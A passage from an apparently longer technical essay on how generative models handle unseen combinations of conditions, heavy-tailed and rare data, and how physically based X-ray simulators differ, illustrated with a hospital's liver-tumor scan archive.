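$$p(x \mid a,b) = \frac{p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)} \;\propto\; \frac{p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)}{p(x)}.$$

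The factor with $p(a,b)$ drops out because it does not depend on $x$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking gradients turns densities into scores:

$$\nabla \log p(x\mid a,b) = \nabla \log p(x \mid a) + \nabla \log p(x\mid b) - \nabla \log p(x).$$

So a sampler needs three scores: one for large tumors, one for left-lobe tumors and one for tumors in general. A network trained on the archive seems able to estimate all three.

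In the archive, $p(a,b)$ is zero because there are no scans of large left-lobe tumors. All of the archive's large tumors are in the right lobe, and the density for left-lobe tumors is zero on those scans, so the product of the two densities is zero for every possible scan. The rule holds in the population, where large left-lobe tumors exist, but the archive's $p(x \mid a)$ differs from the population's.

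*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with rendered scenes of simple objects. If every training image shows one object, an image with two objects has zero density under all of the distributions, so the rule cannot produce one. In experiments with trained models and up to nine locations, the rule often produced images with no objects.

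### When the archive determines the missing combination

Zhang and colleagues worked out conditions under which the population's $p(x\mid a,b)$ can be recovered from data in which $a$ and $b$ never occur together. Their framework, SEDGE, treats a label such as "large" as a consequence of features of the scan. Like the product rule, it assumes that the labels are independent given the features. It also assumes that inclusion in the data depends only on the labels, and it requires each label to occur somewhere in the data.

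Suppose the size label depends only on the tumor's extent $X_1$, the lobe label only on its position $X_2$, and extent and position vary independently in the population. Then

$$p(X_1, X_2 \mid a, b) = p(X_1 \mid a)\;p(X_2\mid b).$$

All the large tumors in the archive are in the right lobe, but this does not distort $p(X_1 \mid a)$, because under the assumption the lobe carries no information about extent. The small tumors in the left lobe supply $p(X_2 \mid b)$ in the same way. The archive therefore determines the whole distribution of the missing combination, including its frequencies.

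When two labels depend on the same feature, the training data don't determine the distribution of their unseen combination. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a peacock eating ice cream, where the beak matters both for being a peacock and for eating. The combined density then has the overall frequency of that kind of beak, $p(\text{beak})$, in its denominator. This frequency includes the cases that the data collection left out, so it can't be calculated from the data. If some value of the shared feature occurs with each label separately, one can still construct valid samples of the combination, but not determine how often each should occur. If the omitted cases are rare enough, the distribution can be recovered approximately.

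Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on artificial data with three features, and a model with the correct sparse links came closer to the held-out region than four alternatives. They also used the framework to steer a text-to-image model with 1.6 billion parameters, and found that its images of peacocks eating ice cream were comparable to GPT-5.2's. This is a less strict test, because the web images used to train such models may well include a peacock with ice cream.

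The hospital's approach depends on tumor extent and position being independent, which the hospital cannot confirm from its archive. A large tumor in the left lobe might press on the stomach in a way that no right-lobe tumor does. The archive would be the same whether or not the population had this effect, as with the ruptures.

### When adding scores is exact

Recovering a distribution in theory does not give a way to sample from it. A diffusion sampler needs the right score at every noise level, and the sum of the separate scores may be right only at zero noise.

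Bradley and colleagues found a condition under which the sum is right throughout, which they call factorized conditionals. Split the pixels into non-overlapping blocks: $M_1$ for one object, $M_2$ for another and $M_0$ for the rest. Replace the general distribution $p(x)$ by a background distribution $p_0$, such as empty scenes, whose blocks are independent of one another. The distribution $p_1$ must match the background everywhere except in $M_1$, and must be independent between $M_1$ and the rest. The same goes for $p_2$ and $M_2$. Then everything outside the relevant block cancels in each ratio:

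$$p_0(x)\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\cdot\frac{p_2(x)}{p_0(x)} = p_0(x_{M_0})\;p_1(x_{M_1})\;p_2(x_{M_2}).$$

Each score difference $\nabla\log p_i - \nabla\log p_0$ is zero outside its own block, so adding it pastes one object into the scene. Diffusion adds independent noise to each pixel, so independent blocks stay independent and the difference remains zero outside its block at every noise level. An ordinary sampler therefore produces the correct combination, which can be outside the support of every distribution that went into it.

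In experiments with single objects on an empty background, adding scores placed several objects correctly in one scene. The results got worse as the number of objects grew, because objects overlap and cast shadows on each other. The condition also explains some odd results with color. Yellow objects differ from the gray background mainly in the blue channel. Adding scores combined them with blue, cyan and magenta objects, which look like the background in that channel, but not with red, green, brown or gray ones.

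The condition extends to any rotation of the pixel coordinates, because Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction. It does not extend to the more complicated transformations that would be needed to separate, say, an animal from an art style. The combined density is still correct in that case, but the noisy versions no longer match. A one-dimensional example with Gaussians centered at zero shows the mismatch. The score of a Gaussian with variance $v$ is $-x/v$, so adding scores means adding reciprocals of variances. Let both conditions have variance 2 and the background variance 4. The target then has

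$$\frac1v = \frac12+\frac12-\frac14 = \frac34, \qquad v \approx 1.33.$$

Adding noise of variance 1 raises the target's variance from 1.33 to 2.33 and the three sources' variances from 2, 2 and 4 to 3, 3 and 5. Adding the first two sources' scores and subtracting the third's gives a variance of $1/(1/3+1/3-1/5) = 2.14$ instead of 2.33. A deterministic sampler that follows this combined score down to zero noise ends with a variance of $2\times2/4 = 1$ instead of 1.33.

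That last step uses a theorem from *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026). Soiffer, Squires and colleagues also found a larger problem than the mismatch.

### A target outside every source

A trained network supplies only estimates of the scores. Soiffer and colleagues separated the effect of this error from the mismatch between noisy versions, using two-dimensional Gaussians for which the exact scores are known. The base has variance 1 in both directions. One condition stretches the horizontal variance to 10 and the other stretches the vertical variance to 10. Multiplying and dividing the densities adds and subtracts the inverse covariance matrices:

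$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac1{10}&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac1{10}\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac1{10}&0\\0&\tfrac1{10}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the result gives a target covariance of 10 times the identity, so the target is a round cloud that is wide in both directions. Much of this cloud lies where the sources have almost no data. Both coordinates are more than 3 away from zero in about 12% of the target's points, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the points from either condition and fewer than one in 100,000 from the base.

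Each condition changes a different coordinate, so the conditionals are factorized and adding exact scores is correct. Any error beyond that of the exact scores must come from the network. The error is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the generated and true points onto many random lines and measures how far the points would have to move along each line to match. It was 0.11 with exact scores, 0.39 with a network trained on 10,000 samples, 0.56 with 1,000 samples, and 0.97 with 100 samples.

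They then applied Feynman-Kac correction, which is designed to fix the mismatch at intermediate noise levels. It runs several samples, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight that tracks how far the summed scores have departed from the intended path. At every step it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. The table gives the errors without correction and with 256 particles for four choices of the base, all with the same two conditions.

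| Variance of the base | Variance of the target | Learned scores | Learned scores, corrected | Exact scores | Exact scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 5.24 | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With bases of variance 10 and 20, the target is in the middle of the training data and sampling works. With a base of variance 1, the correction raises the error from 0.39 to 2.82. The base distribution is $\sqrt{10}-1$, or about 2.16, from the target, so the corrected samples are worse than samples that ignore both conditions. Soiffer and colleagues proved that in the factorized case the exact weights never change, because there is nothing to correct. With learned scores, any change in the weights therefore comes from the network's mistakes, and resampling favors the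 particles whose weights those mistakes raise.

With a base of variance 1.1, the conditionals are no longer factorized, and the correction cuts the error from 0.64 to 0.08 when it uses exact scores. With learned scores, it again makes the results worse. But in a test with mixtures of Gaussians and a target outside the sources, 16 particles cut the learned model's error from 4.0 to 2.2, though the error rose to 2.7 with 256 particles.

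Training a separate network for each condition gave an error of 0.76 in the factorized case, about twice that of a single shared network. Sharing parameters between conditions seems to help here, although separate networks did better on the mixtures.

In the same study, Soiffer and colleagues used a text-to-image model to make 2,000 pictures each of empty living rooms, rooms with a couch, rooms with a second object, and rooms with both. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall away from the couch, or a coffee table, which takes up some of the same floor. They then trained a new network on mixtures of these pictures. When rooms with both objects were common in the training data, adding scores usually produced a couch and a painting but often failed to produce a couch and a table. Correction with 16 particles fixed both cases.

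In the harder version, only 1.7% of the pictures in each mixture showed both objects. The couch and painting sometimes appeared together but often appeared alone, and the couch and table never appeared together. Many images were warped, and correction did not improve the results.

I think the missing objects are weaker evidence than they look. The paper states that the target still consists almost entirely of rooms with both objects, but under the distributions it describes, fewer than 1% of the target's rooms contain both. The base is 95% empty rooms, one condition is 95% rooms with only a couch, and the other is 95% rooms with only the second object. In each distribution, every remaining class has 1.7%. The product rule then gives a couch alone a weight of $0.95\times0.017/0.017 = 0.95$, the second object alone the same, and both together only 0.017 before normalization. A sampler that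 produced mostly single objects would be following the rule correctly, so only the warping clearly counts as a failure. The Gaussian results don't have this problem.

Soiffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to "vanilla" models, meaning networks trained in the standard way on the observed conditions, with nothing in the architecture or training designed for combining conditions. They conjecture that no method applied only at sampling time can make these models efficiently reach targets like the Gaussian one. They expect progress to come from changes to the architecture or training.

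### Building the separation into the network

One such change had already worked in a simple setting. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained networks on rendered scenes with one to three objects and then requested scenes with more. Each model was a single network that received all the requested locations at once, so sampling did not involve adding scores. The models differed in how the training data described the locations, and in two of them the architecture also forced each part of the image to depend only on nearby pixels and nearby requests. The table gives the number of objects up to which each model succeeded at least some of the time.

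| How the request describes the scene | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| A grid marking one object, chosen at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A list of all the objects' coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A grid marking one object, with enforced locality | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| A list of coordinates, with enforced locality | Not tested | 9 | Not tested |

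After training on one to three objects, the network correctly combined up to seven with the grid but only three with the list of coordinates, even though the two contain nearly the same information. So the data alone did not determine whether the network would combine objects correctly. When Bradley enforced locality, both failing models combined up to nine objects.

A theorem in the same paper explains why. Adding scores is exact when each request controls its own block of pixels and the blocks are independent. A distribution has this structure if and only if the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in its block and on the request for that block. Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics also rely on locality for pixels, and Bradley adds locality for requests. Measurements on the trained models agreed with the theorem. At high noise, where the layout forms, the score near a requested location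 in the successful grid model depended mainly on that request. In the failing models, it depended on distant requests or on none.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Bradley gave SDXL, an open text-to-image model, a prompt that assigned a dog, a horse and a cat to the left, middle and right of the picture. Each word had about the same influence everywhere in the image, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. The network's activations do show some sign of separation. If concepts were fully separate, the changes they cause in the activations would be at right angles, with a similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different types, such as an animal and an art style, and 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts of the same type. The difference is modest, and even a similarity of 0 would not be enough to establish real separation.

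SDXL's exact training data is not public, so Bradley also examined a model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs. That model had a similar internal separation and could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from its training set.

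## Rare events and the tails of a distribution

Two of the hospital's 1,000 scans show a tumor larger than 19 mm. A generator trained on these scans can easily produce tumors this large at the wrong rate, because the usual training objectives hardly penalize that error.

### Why training gives rare cases little weight

The denoising loss is an average over all the scans. If the network's error is about the same on each, those two scans account for 0.2% of the loss. Halving the error on both would lower the loss by 0.1%, about as much as cutting the error on the other 998 by 0.1%. The common cases therefore have most of the influence on training.

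Models that maximize likelihood, such as normalizing flows and language models, have the same weakness. If a kind of case has true share $p$ and the model generates it with share $q$, the mismatch adds

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the average loss. Suppose the model generates the case half as often as it should. The added loss is 0.14 if the case makes up half the population, but only 0.0002 if it makes up 1 in 1,000. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, give this focus on the bulk of the data as a key reason why standard generators often misjudge tails.

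Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, showed this effect by adding heavy noise to celebrity photographs and having a diffusion model estimate each clean picture in one step. The estimates recovered features such as the pose in ordinary photographs, but replaced unusual features with common ones in unusual photographs. At high noise, the best estimate is an average over many possible originals, most of which are ordinary.

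This averaging is not a mistake in itself, because with exact scores later steps would still turn some samples into unusual faces at the correct rate. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary samples from an ImageNet model were spread over common and rare kinds of image much as real photographs are. Errors arise where the network has had too few examples to learn the score accurately.

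### Bounded slopes give light tails

The architecture adds another limit when the data have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$. Insurance losses, stock returns and wildfire sizes have heavy tails, as does the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for which $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$ when $x \ge 1$. The Gaussian distribution has light tails.

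A function $f$ is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some number $L$, so that $|f(a)-f(b)| \le L\,|a-b|$ for all $a$ and $b$. Networks built from matrix multiplications and the usual activation functions have this property. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function cannot turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. The proof is short. Setting $b = 0$ gives $|f(z)| \le |f(0)| + L|z|$, and therefore

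$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda |f(Z)|} \;\le\; e^{\lambda |f(0)|}\;\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda L |Z|}.$$

If the noise $Z$ has light tails, the right-hand side is finite for a small enough $\lambda$. The left-hand side is then finite too, so the output has light tails.

For Gaussian noise, the same inequality gives a stronger result. The output can be larger than $t$ only if the noise is larger than $(t-|f(0)|)/L$:

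$$P\big(|f(Z)| > t\big) \;\le\; P\!\left(|Z| > \frac{t-|f(0)|}{L}\right).$$

If $L = 2$ and $f(0) = 0$, an output beyond 20 requires noise beyond 10, which has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. At a billion samples per second, one such output would take about two million years. By contrast, a Pareto variable with exponent 2 exceeds 20 with probability $1/400$.

The limit still holds for real generators, which use many random numbers. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (Engel, Lee and Stillman, 2026) gives it as $P(|f(Z)-m|>t) \le 2e^{-t^2/2L^2}$, where $m$ is the median output. The number of noise inputs does not appear in the bound. With $L = 2$ and $m = 0$, the probability of an output more than 20 from the median is at most $4\times10^{-22}$.

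Jaini and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution and trained Real-NVP, a normalizing flow, on half of them. They measured the tails with a coefficient that is larger for heavier tails. It was 0.81 for the data and 0.15 for both the flow's Gaussian input noise and its output.

Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, tested an even stricter case. They fed a GAN uniform noise, which is bounded, so a generator with bounded slope can only produce bounded output. The training data came from a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that the mean does not exist. The GAN roughly matched the two peaks, but every sample it generated was between −15 and 15. About 4% of draws from a standard Cauchy distribution centered on zero fall outside that interval.

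### How steep the function has to be

The theorem concerns what happens infinitely far out. It does not stop a generator from matching any finite part of a heavy tail, provided its slope can be large enough there. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the increasing function that turns Gaussian noise into exactly the right output is $f(z) = P(Z>z)^{-1/2}$. Its slope can be calculated at any point:

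| Output value | Chance that the Pareto variable exceeds it | Slope of $f$ there | Slope of $\ln f$ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 400 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 198 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,470 | 2.5 |

A network that can reach a slope of 31 can therefore be correct up to the 1-in-400 level, and a data set of 1,000 cases has only two or three examples beyond that. Engel and colleagues concede that the theorem does little to limit accuracy at the levels where banks measure risk. It rules out only an exact match across all levels. In practice, the steep part of the function is hard to learn because so few training points lie there.

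The theorem is also of little relevance to most images, because pixel values are bounded, as are measurements such as the diameter of a tumor inside a liver. A rare diagnosis makes up a small share of the data but is not an extreme value, and a generator can get that share wrong even when the data have no heavy tails.

### Heavier noise or a different last step

One remedy is to start from noise with heavier tails. When Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise and learned its tail heaviness during training, the flow's tail coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.80, close to the correct 0.81. A single heaviness setting may not be enough for data with several variables. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if the noise has equally heavy tails in every direction, flows of this kind produce output whose tails are also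 equally heavy in every direction.

Heavy-tailed inputs also make networks harder to train. In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) gave a small network 100 random inputs and trained it to predict one of them plus a little noise. The best possible average squared error was 1. The median error over five runs was 1.15 with nearly Gaussian inputs and 336 with Cauchy inputs. They therefore keep Gaussian noise as the input and create the heavy tails with a fixed type of final layer, whose slope has no upper limit. On the daily returns of 100 to 300 stocks, this method did better than heavy-tailed input noise, though its lead over the best alternative was small.

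*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) transforms the data instead. Each value $x$ becomes $\ln(1+|x|)$ with its original sign, an ordinary model trains on the transformed values, and the inverse function converts its samples back. The method doesn't require an estimate of how heavy the tail is, and across 2,880 runs it was the only one tested that never diverged badly. It helps because the required slope rises only from 1.6 to 2.5 on a logarithmic scale (last column of the table). However, a bounded-slope model still has Gaussian tails on that scale, and converting them back gives a lognormal tail, which eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. Huster and colleagues saw this in a GAN whose output they exponentiated, which did better than the plain Gaussian version but undercounted extreme values.

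When the data are heavy-tailed, diffusion models also start sampling with the wrong tails. The sampler starts from pure Gaussian noise, but Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* that adding a finite amount of Gaussian noise to heavy-tailed data leaves the tails heavy. They train a normalizing flow to supply the starting point and use the diffusion model to refine it, but have so far tested this only on synthetic data.

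Several groups have instead built diffusion models that use heavy-tailed noise throughout. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) compared one of these, DLPM, with a Gaussian model. They split the bound on the total error into an initialization error, from starting the sampler at pure noise, and a training error, from imperfect denoising. As the length $T$ of the noising process grows, the initialization error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the Gaussian model and exponentially for DLPM. But DLPM's training error grows in proportion to $T$, because the network's mistakes add up over the steps, and with limited data this can outweigh the smaller initialization error. They attribute the faster decrease in initialization error to the way DLPM shrinks the data as it adds noise, rather than to the heavy tails. The two bounds rest on different assumptions, so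 they don't prove that either model is more accurate.

Heavy-tailed models seem to fail when the data has many dimensions and few tail examples. On synthetic heavy-tailed data with 150 dimensions, they did not consistently beat Gaussian models. One of them, t-EDM, hardly differed from a control whose network parameters were all zero, so its tails came from the noise and the sampler rather than from anything it had learned. On wildfire sizes, which are one-dimensional, both heavy-tailed models, also trained on 25,000 examples, clearly improved on their controls.

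Other researchers had also proposed heavy-tailed noise for generating rare classes of images. Cherkaoui and colleagues tested this on a dataset whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest. After a quality filter, the Gaussian model produced rare classes at 56% of their share in real test images, while the two heavy-tailed models produced them at only 11% and 6%. Each result comes from a single training run.

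### Stretching the extremes after training

*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) corrects a trained model's output without changing the model. It writes each sample as a direction and a distance from zero. Beyond some threshold $u$, it fits one Pareto tail to the distances of real samples and another to those of generated samples. It then moves the generated samples beyond $u$ outward so that the two tails match, keeping their directions fixed. For example, if equal shares of real and generated samples exceed $u$, but the real tail has exponent 2 and the generated tail has exponent 4, a generated sample at distance $2u$ moves to $2^{4/2}u = 4u$.

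On the synthetic data, the Gaussian models were reasonably accurate up to about the 1-in-10,000 level and produced too few extremes beyond it. Stretching, with the tail fitted to 5,000 real samples, restored much of the missing tail. Stretching cannot correct directions that the model learned wrongly, such as which variables tend to be extreme together. On the wildfire data, it sometimes overcorrected the far tail because real fire sizes only approximately follow a Pareto distribution.

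### Extrapolating under a stated assumption

The repair relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events rarer than any in the data. If none of 1,000 patients has a tumor above 40 mm, we can conclude without further assumptions only that the rate of such tumors is below about 3 in 1,000. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail has a regular shape, so moderately large values can be used to estimate how likely much larger ones are.

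The main theorem concerns the amount by which a variable exceeds a high threshold $u$. If the distribution of this excess, suitably rescaled, settles down to some limit as $u$ rises, the limit must be a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the size of typical excesses, and the shape $\xi$ determines how the tail continues. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and a negative $\xi$ limits the tail to a largest possible value of $u - \sigma/\xi$. Hickling and Prangle's final layer uses the same formula to convert a Gaussian sample into the value that is equally rare under a generalized Pareto distribution.

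Suppose a second hospital treats liver tumors of every size. Take a threshold of 10 mm and a scale of 2 mm. The chance that a tumor above 10 mm is also above 20 mm is $(1 + 0.2\times10/2)^{-5} = 2^{-5}$, or 3.1%, if the shape is 0.2, and $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, if the shape is 0. The gap widens further out:

| Shape $\xi$ | Share of tumors above 10 mm that exceed 20 mm | Share that exceed 40 mm |
|---|---|---|
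| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 0.8% |

Telling these rows apart takes a lot of data. The standard error of the usual estimate of the shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of cases above the threshold. With 100 tumors above 10 mm and a true shape of 0.2, that is 0.12. Estimates of 0 and 0.4 are both within two standard errors of the truth, but they imply rates of tumors above 40 mm that differ by a factor of about 25,000. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because a fit with a higher shape tends to have a lower scale. But Pachebat calls estimates of tail heaviness "notoriously unstable". The error bound in *Radial Tail Repair* shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases above the threshold, and it grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Lowering the threshold adds cases, but the formula then fits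 less well, because it is exact only in the limit of high thresholds.

Gupta and Deo apply the theory by training a standard GAN only on the directions of samples beyond a moderate threshold and drawing the distances from a fitted Pareto tail. With 10,000 observations, the GAN could learn directions from the most extreme 1%, or 100 samples, while the fitted tail extends the distances to one-in-a-million events, which the data would almost certainly not contain. This works if the directions and the fitted tail stay stable as the threshold rises. Gupta and Deo warn that it may fail if a different mechanism takes over at more extreme levels. For example, tumors that outgrow their blood supply might start to behave differently, and a GAN trained on 100 smaller tumors could not learn that change.

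The theory also extrapolates the distribution the data came from, which may not be the population's. A tail fitted to the first hospital's archive would tend to show a maximum near 20 mm, which would reflect only the hospital's referral rule.

### Steering toward rare cases

Even if a generator has learned a rare case reasonably well, ordinary sampling may seldom produce it. Sehwag and colleagues changed the sampling process to look for such cases. They used an image classifier to extract features from ImageNet photographs and fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class. An image's "hardness" score increased with its distance from the center of its class, as measured by this Gaussian. At each denoising step, they guided the sample toward a higher score.

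Gently pushing the model toward images unlike the rest of their class worked, but a strong push produced unrealistic pictures, since the easiest way to make an image unlike its class is to spoil it. The method therefore adds a second push, from a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Generating 5,000 images in the hardest range timed took 2.8 days on one processor, compared with 16.8 days for sampling normally and discarding images outside that range. The generated images were not copies of training images, as their average distance to the nearest one was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real photographs that the model had not trained on.

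Um and colleagues' method needs no class labels. They add strong noise to an image, have the model estimate the original in one step, and measure the difference between the two. This "minority score" is high for celebrity photographs with hats or eyeglasses, because the model replaces these features with more common ones. A classifier trained to predict the score from a noisy image then steers sampling toward the score the user chooses. They also report better rare samples on medical images. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) removes the classifier and guides sampling with the diffusion model's own estimate of the finished image.

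In the ideal case, all of these methods multiply the generator's density $p(x)$ by a factor $g(x)$ that is larger for rarer images:

$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,g(x).$$

Steering multiplies $p(x)$ by a factor, so it can make an image common if $p(x)$ is 0.0001 but can't produce it if $p(x)$ is zero. It could therefore give the hospital plenty of 19.5 mm tumors, but no ruptured ones. A real network's density outside the data is not exactly zero, so strong enough steering will produce images there, but the training scans don't determine what they look like. A scan of a ruptured tumor from elsewhere would probably get a high minority score because the network would reconstruct it badly, so the method might detect a case that it can't generate.

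Steering also deliberately changes how often each kind of sample appears, as with the generator whose cat pictures were mostly caracals. To estimate a rate from steered samples, one must undo this change by weighting each sample by $1/g(x)$. The corrected rate is still only as accurate as the original generator's, including any error it made in the tail.

### Why a model's own likelihood is a poor guide

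A generator's likelihood estimates can be an unreliable way to find rare images, even though they seem the simplest. Sehwag and colleagues found that a diffusion model's estimates for real ImageNet photographs agreed poorly with two standard measures of how isolated an image is, and with human judgment. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues had reported a more striking failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

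Part of the explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution mostly fall outside its densest region. Suppose a model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The log density of a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the center, which is about 3,072 for the model's own samples. Data from another distribution with the same center and half the variance would have a squared distance of about 1,536, so their log density would be higher by 768. Yet the model would almost never generate them, because the region near the center has so little volume. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed their result partly to this effect, because the house-number pictures vary less than the photographs. Joan Serrà and colleagues added in 2019 that simple images, whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbors, tend to get high likelihood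 whatever they show.

In 2020, Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh raised the more basic objection that density depends on the coordinates. Suppose tumor diameters are spread evenly from 5 to 20 mm, so that every diameter has the same density. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so if we record volume instead, large tumors are spread over a much wider range of values. The density for a 20 mm tumor is then a sixteenth of that for a 5 mm tumor, even though the patients are the same.

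Sehwag and colleagues measure density in a classifier's features, which is also a choice of coordinates. Their sampler sometimes reached low density by changing the brightness, zooming in or replacing the background. A hospital that used this method to generate rare scans could get unusual contrast settings instead of unusual tumors.

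## How physically based simulators differ

A hospital that needs scans of 30 mm liver tumors can also compute such scans. Someone builds a digital liver with a 30 mm tumor and runs a program that calculates how X-rays would cross the body and what the scanner would record. The program needs a description of the body, equations for the X-rays and a value for every quantity in those equations, but no archive of similar scans. An error in the description, equations or values carries over into the scans.

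### From a digital body to an image

Breast imaging provides a well-documented example. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, write their simulator as two functions. The object model $D$ turns a list of physical properties $x$, such as the density of the breast and the radius of a mass, into a three-dimensional digital breast. The device model $I$ takes that breast and a list of machine settings $y$, such as the radiation dose, and returns an image:

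$$r = I\big(D(x),\,y\big).$$

Both functions use random numbers. The object model scatters ducts, blood vessels and ligaments at random within the breast, so two breasts with the same properties still differ in detail. The device model uses random numbers for the paths of the X-rays.

A learned generator also turns random numbers into images, and a conditional one accepts a size as well. But it learns how to respond to that size from its training pairs, which is why the networks of Sethi and colleagues drew good circles up to 24 pixels and bad ones from 27. In the simulator, the radius is a length in the digital breast. If the user doubles it, the X-rays cross a mass twice as wide, and the equations determine the rest of the image.

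The device model uses the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a result by simulating many random cases and counting what happens. In simplified form, the program does this for each photon, the smallest unit of X-ray light:

1. It draws the photon's energy and direction, based on the known output of the X-ray tube.
2. It draws the distance to the photon's first collision. If the tissue stops or deflects photons at a rate of $\mu$ per centimeter, a photon gets past depth $t$ with probability $e^{-\mu t}$. A random number $U$ between 0 and 1 therefore gives a distance of $-\ln U/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.5$, a draw of 0.5 means 1.4 cm and a draw of 0.05 means 6 cm.
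3. It makes another draw to decide whether the tissue absorbs the photon or scatters it in a new direction. The probabilities come from measurements on each kind of tissue. A scattered photon goes back to step 2.
4. If the photon reaches the detector, the program adds its energy to a pixel, along with the blur and electronic noise of the real machine.

Simulating an image of a fatty breast at the full recommended dose takes about 22 billion photons. The image's grain comes from random variation in the number of photons reaching each pixel, as in a real mammogram.

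### Two measurements and a law

Suppose someone sends an X-ray beam through blocks of a uniform material and measures the fraction that gets through. If every thin layer stops the same share of the photons that reach it, the beam weakens in proportion to its remaining strength, $dI/dt = -\mu I$. For $\mu = 0.5$ per centimeter, the solution is

$$\frac{I}{I_0} = e^{-0.5t},$$

where $I_0$ is the strength of the beam before it enters the block and $t$ is the thickness in centimeters. The measurements cover only two blocks, of 2 cm and 6 cm, and give transmissions of 0.368 and 0.050. How much would get through 12 cm?

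One way to answer is to draw a straight line through the two transmissions. Another is to draw a straight line through their logarithms, −1 and −3, and convert the result back.

| Thickness | Correct transmission | Line through the transmissions | Line through the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.135 | 0.209 | 0.135 |
| 8 cm | 0.018 | −0.11 | 0.018 |
| 12 cm | 0.0025 | −0.43 | 0.0025 |

The line through the transmissions predicts −0.43 at 12 cm, which is impossible because a beam cannot have a negative number of photons left. The line through the logarithms is exactly right, although it contains no physics. Both lines fit the same two measurements perfectly and differ only in the assumed form of the curve.

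Extrapolation therefore depends on the assumed mathematical form, which need not come from a simulator. A physicist can write the exponential law into a simulator, and a statistician can fit a line to the logarithm of the transmission without knowing the physics. The designer of a neural network can have it predict that logarithm, which would at least rule out negative transmission. The simulator's advantage is that physicists have tested the exponential law in many materials and far beyond 6 cm, whereas the assumption of a Pareto tail for tumor sizes, for example, rests on a few large cases.

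Running the simulator for longer doesn't add to this knowledge. If a million photons enter the 12 cm block, about 2,500 get through, give or take 50. Simulating more photons would reduce the relative error, but the estimate would still converge to the value implied by the equations and the chosen $\mu$. If the true $\mu$ is 0.4, the simulator will converge to 0.0025 when the correct fraction is 0.0082.

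### A clinical trial without patients

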